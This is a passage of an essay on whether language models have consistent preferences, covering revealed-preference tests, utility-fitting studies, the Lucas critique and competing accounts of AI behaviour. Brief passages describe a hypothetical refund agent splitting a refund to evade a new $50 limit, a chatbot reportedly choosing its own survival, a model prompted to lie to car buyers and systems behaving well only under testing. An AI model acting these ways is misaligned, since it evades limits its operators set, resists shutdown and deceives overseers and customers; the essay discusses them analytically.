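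A defender can restrict the theory to experienced people, but must identify them before seeing whether their choices fit. List did this by separating dealers from ordinary consumers. "Market experience" is too broad a restriction, because the people in the auctions run by Loomes and colleagues had six rounds of it and kept reversing their preferences. In these experiments, people corrected a mistake when feedback revealed that particular mistake. Chu and Chu's participants lost money a few minutes after contradicting themselves, and people who asked too much in an auction could see that they had failed to sell.

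People may never get such feedback on a mistake that does them little harm. In 2010, Berg and Gigerenzer knew of no study showing that people who violate the axioms earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. The violations may therefore be harmless, in which case economists should be slower to call them mistakes. The lack of evidence also means that nobody should count on ordinary life to correct them.

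Restricting the theory to people who get good feedback leaves out some of the choices economists most want to predict. A worker who picks a pension fund at 25 may not find out until 65 whether it was a good choice. An AI agent whose weights stay fixed after its release could get feedback immediately and still lose money on the same preference reversal every day.

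## Testing the choices of language models

Experimenters can question a language model far more thoroughly than a person, because it doesn't get tired and a new session contains nothing from the last one unless the experimenter puts it there. Most tests of whether a model is consistent use gambles or pairs of statements, but some use an older method from economics that needs only a record of what someone bought and at what prices.

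### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit every week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 bananas. In the second week, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 bananas. The second basket would have cost only $8 in the first week, so she could have had it and $2 worth of extra fruit. Her choice reveals that she prefers the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $8 in the second week, when she chose the second. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both weeks, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

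The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out this kind of contradiction. If her purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that she likes one basket at least as much as another, then the first basket must have cost at least as much as the second at the prices she faced when she bought the second.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good fits them all. To test purchases using his theorem, we look for a utility *u*<sub>t</sub> and a positive number *λ*<sub>t</sub>, roughly the value of an extra dollar, for each week *t*. For every other week *s*, *u*<sub>s</sub> − *u*<sub>t</sub> must be no more than *λ*<sub>t</sub> × (cost of basket *s* at week *t*'s prices − amount spent in week *t*). For our shopper, this requires *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub> ≤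 *λ*<sub>1</sub> × (8 − 10) and *u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *λ*<sub>2</sub> × (8 − 10). Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

GARP either holds or fails, so a shopper fails whether she contradicts herself over a cent or over $2. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures the size of the contradiction. We count a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what she spent, and lower *e* from 1 until the contradictions disappear. Our shopper could have bought the other basket each week for $8 of her $10, so the contradiction disappears only when *e* falls below 0.8, and her CCEI is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has a CCEI of 1. The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a shopper with one contradiction in 25 weeks can score the same as a shopper with many.

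### What a random shopper would score

Suppose a second shopper divides his $10 between apples and bananas at random in the same two weeks. He contradicts himself only if he buys fewer than three and a third apples when they cost $1 and fewer than three and a third bananas when they cost $1. Each has a probability of 1/3, so he contradicts himself one time in nine. His CCEI averages about 0.83 when he does, so his overall average is about 0.98. A score of 0.98 on this test is therefore no evidence that someone has any preferences.

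More budgets make the test harder to pass by luck. With 25 weeks, a contradiction could appear in any of 300 pairs of weeks, or in longer chains. Prices also have to change. If only the shopper's income changes, she cannot violate GARP, because what she buys in a rich week is always too expensive in a poor one. An experimenter therefore needs to report what random choices would score on the same budgets.

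A simple rule can pass a test that random choices fail. Someone who always splits her money equally between two goods never violates GARP, and neither does someone who always spends it all on the cheaper one. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the chooser weighed the options.

### Language models with a budget

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, budgets to spend in tasks covering risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. He cautions that each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. He thinks the tests were demanding enough for Chen and colleagues' purposes, but that models might be less consistent in richer settings.

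In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated two of these tasks with four newer models. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. In the risk task, chance decided which account paid out. In the sharing task, one account belonged to the model and the other to a stranger. The payments were imaginary, and each model completed the 25 rounds 100 times.

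| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, range across earlier experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Wang and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that divided their points at random, and these scored significantly lower than every model in both tasks. The models' scores are therefore evidence of consistency, although they don't exclude the possibility that the models followed a simple rule.

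The two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, scored lower when all 25 rounds came in a single prompt instead of one after another, and also when they had to pick from 21 listed allocations instead of naming their own. Putting all the rounds in one prompt did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. But whether the rounds come together or one after another, a model can see the answers it has already given. Andrews and Sarkar found that contradictions between probabilities nearly vanished when a model handled related questions together, so a model's consistency in one long conversation may not carry over to 25 separate ones.

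### Utility functions that emerge with scale

Most requests to a chatbot don't involve budgets. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function could describe a model's preferences over almost anything. They wrote 500 statements, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two statements they would prefer to be true. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

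Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as varying around an average, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If outcome *x* has average utility *μ*<sub>x</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>x</sub>², the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>)/√(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. They fitted the averages and variances to each model's answers and measured how well the fitted values predicted its choices.

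The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Among the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random between each pair. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the lottery was an event such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", for which the model had to supply each candidate's probability of winning itself.

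They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the option they gave the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is much weaker than the evidence from pairs, since in up to 40% of answers the model didn't choose the option its utility function ranked first.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They drew conclusions from the fitted utilities that the models might deny if asked outright, for example that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

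One of their results doesn't fit the ideal agent well. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models' valuations of delayed money followed a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's do. Someone who discounts this way might take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, but prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. Asked again after a year, she would switch to the $1,000. So some regularities that grow with scale don't make models more consistent.

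### A better generator and a parrot

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy. They ask whether a model's preferences also hold when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. A model that would rather receive a decent generator than a parrot should also prefer an excellent generator to the parrot. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular, since it prefers the excellent generator to the decent one, the decent one to the parrot, and the parrot to the excellent one.

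They took statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, write three better and three worse versions of each. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the seven versions formed a ladder from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders that passed. They asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, switching the order of the options halfway, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and fixed statement, they plotted how often the model chose the ladder's version at each of the seven steps, which gave 3,000 curves per model. They counted a curve as ordered if it never fell from one step to the next.

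| Model | Curves in order, reasoning off | Curves in order, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering helped five of these models and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had 60.0% of its curves in order without any reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They conjecture that distillation may make a model's choices more coherent.

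The models could usually tell the versions apart. When Ajayi and colleagues had them compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. The reversals happened when the models compared those versions with something else.

Requiring all seven steps to be in order is a strict test. If each of the six moves from one step to the next had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only about 74% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted the closest rising curve to each set of results, and it explained about 93% of the variation on average. Most choices therefore moved in the right direction, and a utility function could predict them fairly well even though a large share of the curves contained a reversal.

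The measure is also lenient because it counts a flat curve as being in order. A model that always chose the first option listed would choose the improving option half the time at every step and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most curves in order but the smallest share with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58%. Its flat curves may be sensible, since a statement about a war might outweigh any generator, however good. But the score doesn't distinguish models that respond consistently to improvements from models that don't respond to them.

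The results also differed widely between topics. With reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species were in order, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only four ladders concerned life and species and three concerned personal freedom, so a few oddly worded statements could account for much of the gap.

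### Rankings that appear only in the average

Both of these studies combined answers given with the options in different orders. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this averaging. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral principle such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles made 21 pairs in a set. Each model judged stories at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders, which made 12 sets per model and 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning first.

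In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles agreed with the majority of the model's answers for every pair. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 416. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets.

These results look much worse than the cycle rate of under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found, but part of the difference comes from counting sets of principles instead of triples. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. A model can therefore have very few cycles among its triples and still often lack a complete ranking.

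The effect of option order is harder to excuse. Wasson and colleagues compared each set of stories with the same set in the opposite order. The result, either a ranking or a particular way of failing to have one, differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in the ranking of xAI's Grok. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but its results matched in only three of six comparisons.

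When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. In all four, physical harm was the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set.

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of presenting the options can produce a consistent ranking even when the answers in each order form a cycle. Suppose that with the options in one order, a model judges harm worse than cheating 90% of the time, cheating worse than disloyalty 90% of the time, and harm worse than disloyalty only 40% of the time. Its majority judgments form a cycle. With the options reversed, the three figures are 40%, 40% and 90%, which gives a cycle in the other direction. All three averages are 65%, so the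 model appears to judge harm worst, then cheating, then disloyalty.

Anyone who wants to predict a model's answers to thousands of requests in no particular order needs to average, as Mazeika and colleagues did. But a person who asks a question sees the answer to one wording with the options in one order, and a utility function fitted to averages may predict that answer badly.

### An option nobody should want

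Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios and allowed them to answer only with a letter. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A language model calculates its probabilities for the next word from scores, using a standard formula. Buchanan and Foster show that this formula is the same as one economists have long used to describe partly random choices, with the scores as utilities. They could read the scores directly for models whose weights are public.

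The match between the formulas doesn't show that the scores measure how much the model likes a portfolio. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios labeled A and B, most of the models strongly favored one of the letters. This bias could decide the choice between two nearly equal portfolios. For most of their other tests, they presented each menu in both orders and canceled out the effect of position.

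After that correction, every model preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. The researchers also tested transitivity on chains in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third. Claude 4.5 Haiku also preferred the first to the third in 86% of these chains, the lowest share of any model, and several models did so in 100%. A model that answered at random would do so in 50%.

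The models did worse when the menu included a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to the other two. The third portfolio should not affect the choice between them. Buchanan and Foster measured how much it changed the odds of choosing one over the other, using an index that is 1 if the odds stay the same and 2/3 if they double or halve. The scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15.

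A low score on this index need not mean that a model's choices change much. If a model's odds in favor of a portfolio fall from 1,000 to 1 to 65 to 1, it will still nearly always choose that portfolio. Buchanan and Foster note that the instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent. A model can also score high because its preferences are weak, and one that tossed a coin every time would score a perfect 1. Buchanan and Foster estimate that an extra percentage point of return, with their measure of risk held constant, multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by about 4.4 for Gemma 4 but only 1.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's odds may have stayed steady because it responded only weakly to differences between portfolios.

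Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function, *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* the standard deviation and *β* the aversion to risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, with *β* ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. A model with this utility function would choose a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% over one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35% if its *β* were above about 0.0056. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, at 0.0031, would choose the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, the safer one.

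They also changed the model's attitude to risk by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward a *β* of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new menus, the copies had a measured *β* of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training almost removed the preference for one letter when the portfolios were identical, but the more risk-averse copy was less transitive than the original and more easily swayed by an inferior third option. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to follow a chosen utility function closely, at least on one narrow kind of choice.

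### Reasoning, fear and roles

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning made models of different sizes and from different developers comply better with the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They then studied Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. Without special instructions, it chose between a certain sum and a gamble almost exactly by their expected value. It did not give extra weight to small chances or to losses, as people do.

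The model still violated expected utility theory in other ways. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. Suppose someone would rather bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than on a bag with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins. She is acting as if red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the second bag, although the two chances must add up to 100%. No utility function with consistent probabilities can explain this preference, though many people think caution about unknown odds is reasonable.

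Tak and colleagues also tried to make the model emotional, by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with that feeling to the network's internal activity. When prompted to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth much more than the certain sum. But both methods reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A prompt can therefore greatly change a model's preferences without making its choices under that prompt much less consistent.

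Wang and colleagues found the same when they told models to act as people of various ages, ethnic groups, education levels and occupations. These personas significantly changed how the models behaved in games about sharing and risk. But in 112 comparisons of CCEI scores with and without a persona, none showed a significant difference.

According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found the opposite, that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. The two studies used different personas and may have differed in other important ways, so it is still unclear whether roles generally make models less consistent.

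A model could also fail a test because the tester combined answers from different roles. Suppose that a model always spends 80% of its money on bananas in one role and 80% on apples in another. Each role is consistent. With $10, when apples cost $1 and bananas $2, the model buys 2 apples and 4 bananas in the first role. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 apples and 2 bananas in the second. Together, these are the same purchases as the inconsistent shopper's, which have a CCEI of 0.8. Andrews therefore recommends that testers fix one role for each batch of questions and judge consistency within it, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree.

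That rule is reasonable for testing, but it limits what a good score shows. If a company uses one language model as a buyer under one prompt and as a financial adviser under another, the model may choose consistently in each role but with different utility functions. It would then be wrong to treat the model as one agent, even if it passed both tests.

### Why the results differ

Studies that found nearly perfect consistency mostly used a narrow range of questions. Chen and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, had models divide money between two accounts, while Buchanan and Foster varied only two numbers in a fixed sentence. A model can be consistent in such tasks by following one simple rule about numbers. Ajayi and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues used statements about politics, health or loyalty, where no such rule is available. But Mazeika and colleagues covered a wider range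 of subjects than any of these studies and still found very few cycles, so the range of questions can't fully explain why the results differ.

More of the difference comes from how the studies treated wording. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options before looking for cycles, and Buchanan and Foster canceled out the effect of position before testing transitivity. Both procedures remove a kind of inconsistency that Wasson and colleagues kept and counted. The first two studies therefore test whether a utility function describes a model's typical choices, and the evidence suggests that it often does, at least roughly. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a model makes the same choice when only the presentation changes, and it often doesn't.

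The dispute over whether utility functions emerge with scale is harder to settle. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models, using scores on a general exam to measure scale, while Ajayi and colleagues drew their conclusion mostly from three sizes of GPT-5.4 and a few other recent models. If distillation passes on coherence as well as skill, small recent models might be coherent even though coherence first appeared with scale. A better test would compare models of different sizes trained in the same way on the same text. More reasoning helped in most of the comparisons, but Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, tested models that answered without reasoning first, so their results may understate what the same developers' reasoning models can do.

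### What passing would prove

Andrews proposes using tests such as GARP both to evaluate models and to train them. A tester generates a set of budgets, asks the model to divide the money, and calculates a penalty of 1 minus the CCEI. Developers can then adjust the model's weights to reduce the penalty. Like the Dutch-book penalty that Andrews and Sarkar suggested, this one requires no right answers. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalizing contradictions between the model's choices, which would capture the sensitivity to wording that averaging hides.

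These tests are appealing because they are conclusive for the choices they cover. By Afriat's theorem, if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function fits all of them. The theorem applies to any finite record of purchases, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over every possible lottery, which nobody can observe in full.

The CCEI can miss violations of GARP. Suppose a shopper has $9 to spend. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, she buys 1 apple and 4 bananas, although 3 of each would also have cost $9. When apples cost $2 and bananas $1, she buys 3 of each, although 1 apple and 4 bananas would have cost only $6. She violates GARP, but her CCEI is 1, because shrinking her budget by any amount removes the first comparison. Andrews proves that such exact ties almost never occur if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, and the model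 spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices and income.

A test of purchases also doesn't test the model's beliefs. A model might give consistent probabilities and make consistent purchases, but still bet against its own forecasts. For example, it might put the chance of rain at 70% and then pay more for a ticket that wins if the day is dry than for one that wins if it rains. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain a person's choices among such tickets. Andrews had found no study that applied it to a language model, but he cites Yamin and colleagues, who found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions.

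Andrews says that a coherent model may have terrible beliefs and goals. The theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits the purchases, and usually many different ones do. He therefore proposes adding the penalty to other training signals rather than using it alone. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by always splitting its budget equally between two goods, even if it were buying bandages and parking signs for a hospital.

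## Predicting behavior in conditions not yet seen

Consistency tests examine choices a system has already made. People usually want a model of an AI system to predict choices it has not made yet, often on unfamiliar tasks, or the choices of a successor that nobody has trained. Friedman likewise wanted economics to produce generalizations that yield correct predictions "about the consequences of any change in circumstances". A model can fit every recorded choice without meeting that standard.

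### A road test and a mechanic

Daniel Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, reconstructs an argument that he thinks many economists have taken from Friedman. The argument is that a good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it predicts them, and it doesn't matter whether its assumptions are true.

Hausman criticizes this argument by applying it to used cars. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so by the same reasoning the only test of a used car is whether it does, and nothing a buyer finds under the hood matters.

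It is a mistake to treat a road test as if it covered the car's whole future, because it might cover only 10 of the next 50,000 miles, on dry roads in April. A buyer who could watch all of those miles would have no reason to open the hood. But a mechanic who finds a cracked radiator hose learns something about the miles the test left out, such as a mountain pass in August. Hausman thinks inspection matters most when the car has broken down or the owner wants to use it in new circumstances. He thinks economists should inspect a theory's assumptions for the same reason, since we need theories mainly where we don't already know whether their predictions are right.

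He doesn't require every assumption in a model to be true. The false assumption that goods are infinitely divisible hardly matters in a market for grain, just as a broken air conditioner hardly matters in Alaska. He also grants that a long record of success reduces the need for inspection, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run for seven years without trouble.

A defender of Friedman can accept much of this. Friedman held that a hypothesis must come with a statement of the conditions under which it works, so anyone who applies it elsewhere has left its stated range. This is little help to someone who has to predict behavior in new conditions, because Friedman expected people to learn the range largely from failures.

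The defender can also say that the mechanic relies on predictions, since a cracked hose is a bad sign only because cars with cracked hoses have overheated before. Hausman would agree, because he thinks we should judge whether a theory's assumptions are adequate by how well all its predictions succeed. He and Friedman disagree about which predictions count. Friedman cared about prices and output, while Hausman thinks that what managers told Lester is also evidence about the theory of the firm.

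### A tax credit that comes and goes

By the 1970s, economists were forecasting with large sets of equations estimated from past data, and governments used the same equations to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the short-term forecasts were good but argued that their accuracy was no evidence that the equations could predict what a new policy would do. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy can change the relationships the equations describe.

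One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how firms' investment responds to taxes, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments fighting a recession want firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy now instead of later.

In Lucas's model, a firm compares what a machine will earn with what it costs to use it for a year. He assumed that capital costs 14% a year and that machines wear out at 15% a year. A $100 machine would then cost $29 to use for a year, because the firm pays $114 including interest and still has 85% of a machine, worth $85, at the end.

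With a 10% credit, the machine costs $90, or $102.60 with interest. If everyone expects the credit to last, next year's buyers will also pay 10% less, so the remaining 85% is worth only $76.50. A year's use costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit will be gone next year, the remaining 85% is worth the full $85, and a year's use costs only $17.60. Firms may also put off buying while there is no credit, because machines bought now will lose value if it returns.

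| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use without the credit | Cost with the credit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once introduced, the credit is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| No credit for five years on average, then one year with it | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| The credit applies every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In this model, the extra machinery firms want is proportional to the saving. An economist who assumes the credit is permanent will therefore underestimate its effect by a factor of about 4.5 in the second case and about 7 in the third. Lucas thought the true factors would be somewhat smaller, because real firms take longer than a year to adjust. But the economist could not detect the error from any amount of data on permanent tax changes.

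Later work supports Lucas on the tax credit. In *Investment, Taxation, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Dufour estimated a version of the Hall-Jorgenson model on American data from 1956 to 1972. The estimated relationship broke down around the time the credit was first introduced, and the model predicted too little investment, as his argument implies.

The evidence on inflation is more mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied about a century of British and American data and found that the equations for wages shifted substantially when the behavior of inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the postwar system of fixed exchange rates broke down. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the American change of monetary policy in October 1979 had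 little direct effect on the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982, though it substantially affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. So people don't always adjust quickly to a new policy, and we can't predict from Lucas's argument how quickly they will.

Friedman's defenders can cite Lucas in support. Lucas named Friedman among the economists who had anticipated his criticism, and he did not ask any managers how they think. The firms he models are as-if maximizers that know the odds of a tax change and adjust within a year. He proposed predicting how a maximizer would respond to the new policy, instead of extrapolating from past behavior. This works better only if firms respond roughly as maximizers would. If they mostly follow customary rules, as Alchian thought, equations fitted to past behavior may remain accurate for years after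 a policy changes.

### An AI agent under a new rule

The same question arises when a company changes the rules for an AI agent. Suppose developers trained an agent to handle complaints and rewarded it for high customer ratings. So far, it has refunded every claim under $200. A model in which the agent habitually grants refunds fits this record perfectly, and so does one in which it pursues high ratings by any available means. The company now limits each refund to $50. If the first model is right, the agent will pay the small claims and refuse the rest. If the second is right, it may pay a $120 claim as three refunds of $40.

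Adding a safeguard is also a change of policy, so a record from before the safeguard existed may not show how a system will behave under it. The company can run a copy of the agent under the new limit before any customer deals with it, whereas the economists had to wait for the government to introduce a tax credit.

Lucas also noticed how forecasters kept their equations accurate. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term, and they rarely used data from before 1947. Someone who refits a utility function to an AI system after every update could also predict its behavior accurately for years without knowing how it will respond to a big change.

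Hausman's car is a good comparison for an AI system that moves to new tasks, but a more capable successor is more like next year's car from the same factory. The old Mustang's seven years without trouble are evidence about the new car only to the extent that the two are similar. Developers can use new training methods as well as more computation, so a test of one model may be weak evidence about the next.

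Mullins's blog series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) compares the economists' debate with a debate in machine learning over whether people need to understand how a model reaches its predictions. Mullins thinks Friedman talked about economic theories much as engineers talk about black-box models, which they trust only on data similar to the training data. He thinks Hausman's point should be intuitive to engineers, who consider how each kind of model will behave on unusual inputs when choosing one.

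Suppose a formula predicts a house's price, in thousands of dollars, as 100 + 4*a* − 0.01*a*², where *a* is its area in square meters. Between 50 and 200 square meters, it gives sensible prices from $275,000 to $500,000. For a mansion of 1,000 square meters, it gives minus $5.9 million. Anyone who reads the formula can predict this failure, because the negative last term outweighs the others when the area is large enough. A model that sorts houses into groups and gives each group's average price would value the mansion at about $500,000, which is also wrong but less absurd. A test on ordinary houses might not distinguish the two models.

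### Asking, rerunning and reading the scores

We can't work out a language model's behavior by reading its weights, as we could with a short formula, but we can study the model in ways that economists can't study a businessman.

Hausman quotes a note in which Friedman allowed that questionnaires may be "extremely valuable in suggesting leads" when a prediction has failed, but thought them almost entirely useless for testing a hypothesis. A businessman may not know why he set a price, or may prefer a flattering explanation, and nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions to see whether he would set the same price again.

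A language model's account of its own reasoning deserves similar suspicion. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds imagine a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what the object was. It names something that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. It had not chosen an object at the start, though a player who saw only the first reply would have no reason to suspect this.

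Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object in a guessing game by writing it down in hidden notes. The tester could then rerun the game from a point before or after the note. The same method can help show whether an AI agent is committed to a goal. A tester can save a copy of the agent halfway through a task, run it 100 times from there, and see whether it reaches the same result by different routes.

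Rerunning the same prompt can also help show why a model said something false. If the model is making things up, its answers will vary widely from run to run. If it has learned something false, it will usually repeat the same answer. If it is playing a deceptive character, its answers may also be steady, but they should change with what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model prompted to cheat people who buy cars. It would probably lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can catch it. But the tester has to guess which contexts matter, and a system that could recognize tests might behave well in all of them.

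When a model's weights are public, a tester can also read its scores for each possible next word, as Buchanan and Foster did. This lets the tester find an answer that the model would give once in 10,000 runs without running it 10,000 times.

But these scores apply to words rather than goals. A booking agent might recommend the cheapest flight because that usually earns a good rating, or because that flight is at the top of the page, and the scores could be the same either way. Testers can also look at the activity inside the network, much as a mechanic looks inside an engine. Mechanics know what a cracked hose means because they have seen many engines fail. Testers would need a similar record of which patterns of activity came before which failures, and a record from one model may not apply to its successor.

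### One goal, a part to play, or a mess

Researchers have described AI systems in at least three ways that lead to different predictions about longer tasks and more capable systems. Omohundro expected systems to become consistent maximizers as they improve. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a part. The chatbot predicts how a text will continue, so if the text so far describes a helpful assistant, it continues as that assistant would. They compare it to an improvising actor who has not settled on one character and has fewer possible characters left as the scene develops. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory, in which more intelligent systems behave less coherently and a single goal describes them less well.

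The table contains inferences from these accounts. Their proponents did not all state them as predictions about the same experiment.

| Model | Longer tasks | More capable systems | Same task run many times | New role in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent goal | The system notices and corrects its errors. | They depart from the goal less often. | Routes differ, but results are similar. | Its manner may change, but its aim does not. |
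| A part to play | It stays in character until the text suggests another one. | They play more parts, and play them better. | Results vary where the text leaves the character open. | Its apparent aim changes with the role. |
| Growing inconsistency | Its errors accumulate in no particular direction. | They make fewer errors, but a larger share of them follow no pattern. | Results vary widely. | Results vary widely in every role. |

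A system with a fixed goal and a system playing a role should respond differently to the threat of being switched off. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. A system with a fixed goal should protect whatever serves that goal. Shanahan and colleagues expect a role-playing system to say what a human or a fictional robot might say, and they think its character might try to save the computers it runs on, all the running copies of the model, or only the current conversation. They warn that such a character could still do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

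Some experiments on consistency support the role-playing account. For example, Tak and colleagues' fear prompt changed a model's preferences far more than its consistency. However, Shanahan and colleagues were describing models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into commercial products, and they said it was unclear how well their account would apply after that training. They also cite a finding that some training on human ratings made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Such training may teach a model to play one character more reliably, or it may create something more like a goal. The main evidence for a consistent goal is the disputed finding by Mazeika and colleagues that a utility function fits larger models better than smaller ones.

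### Thirty answers to the same question

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more inconsistent by asking them each question at least 30 times. They divided a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, how much its answers differ from that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

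Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always answers B has only bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A half of the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time. Using squared errors, its total error is 1, of which 0.375 is bias and 0.625 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 62.5%.

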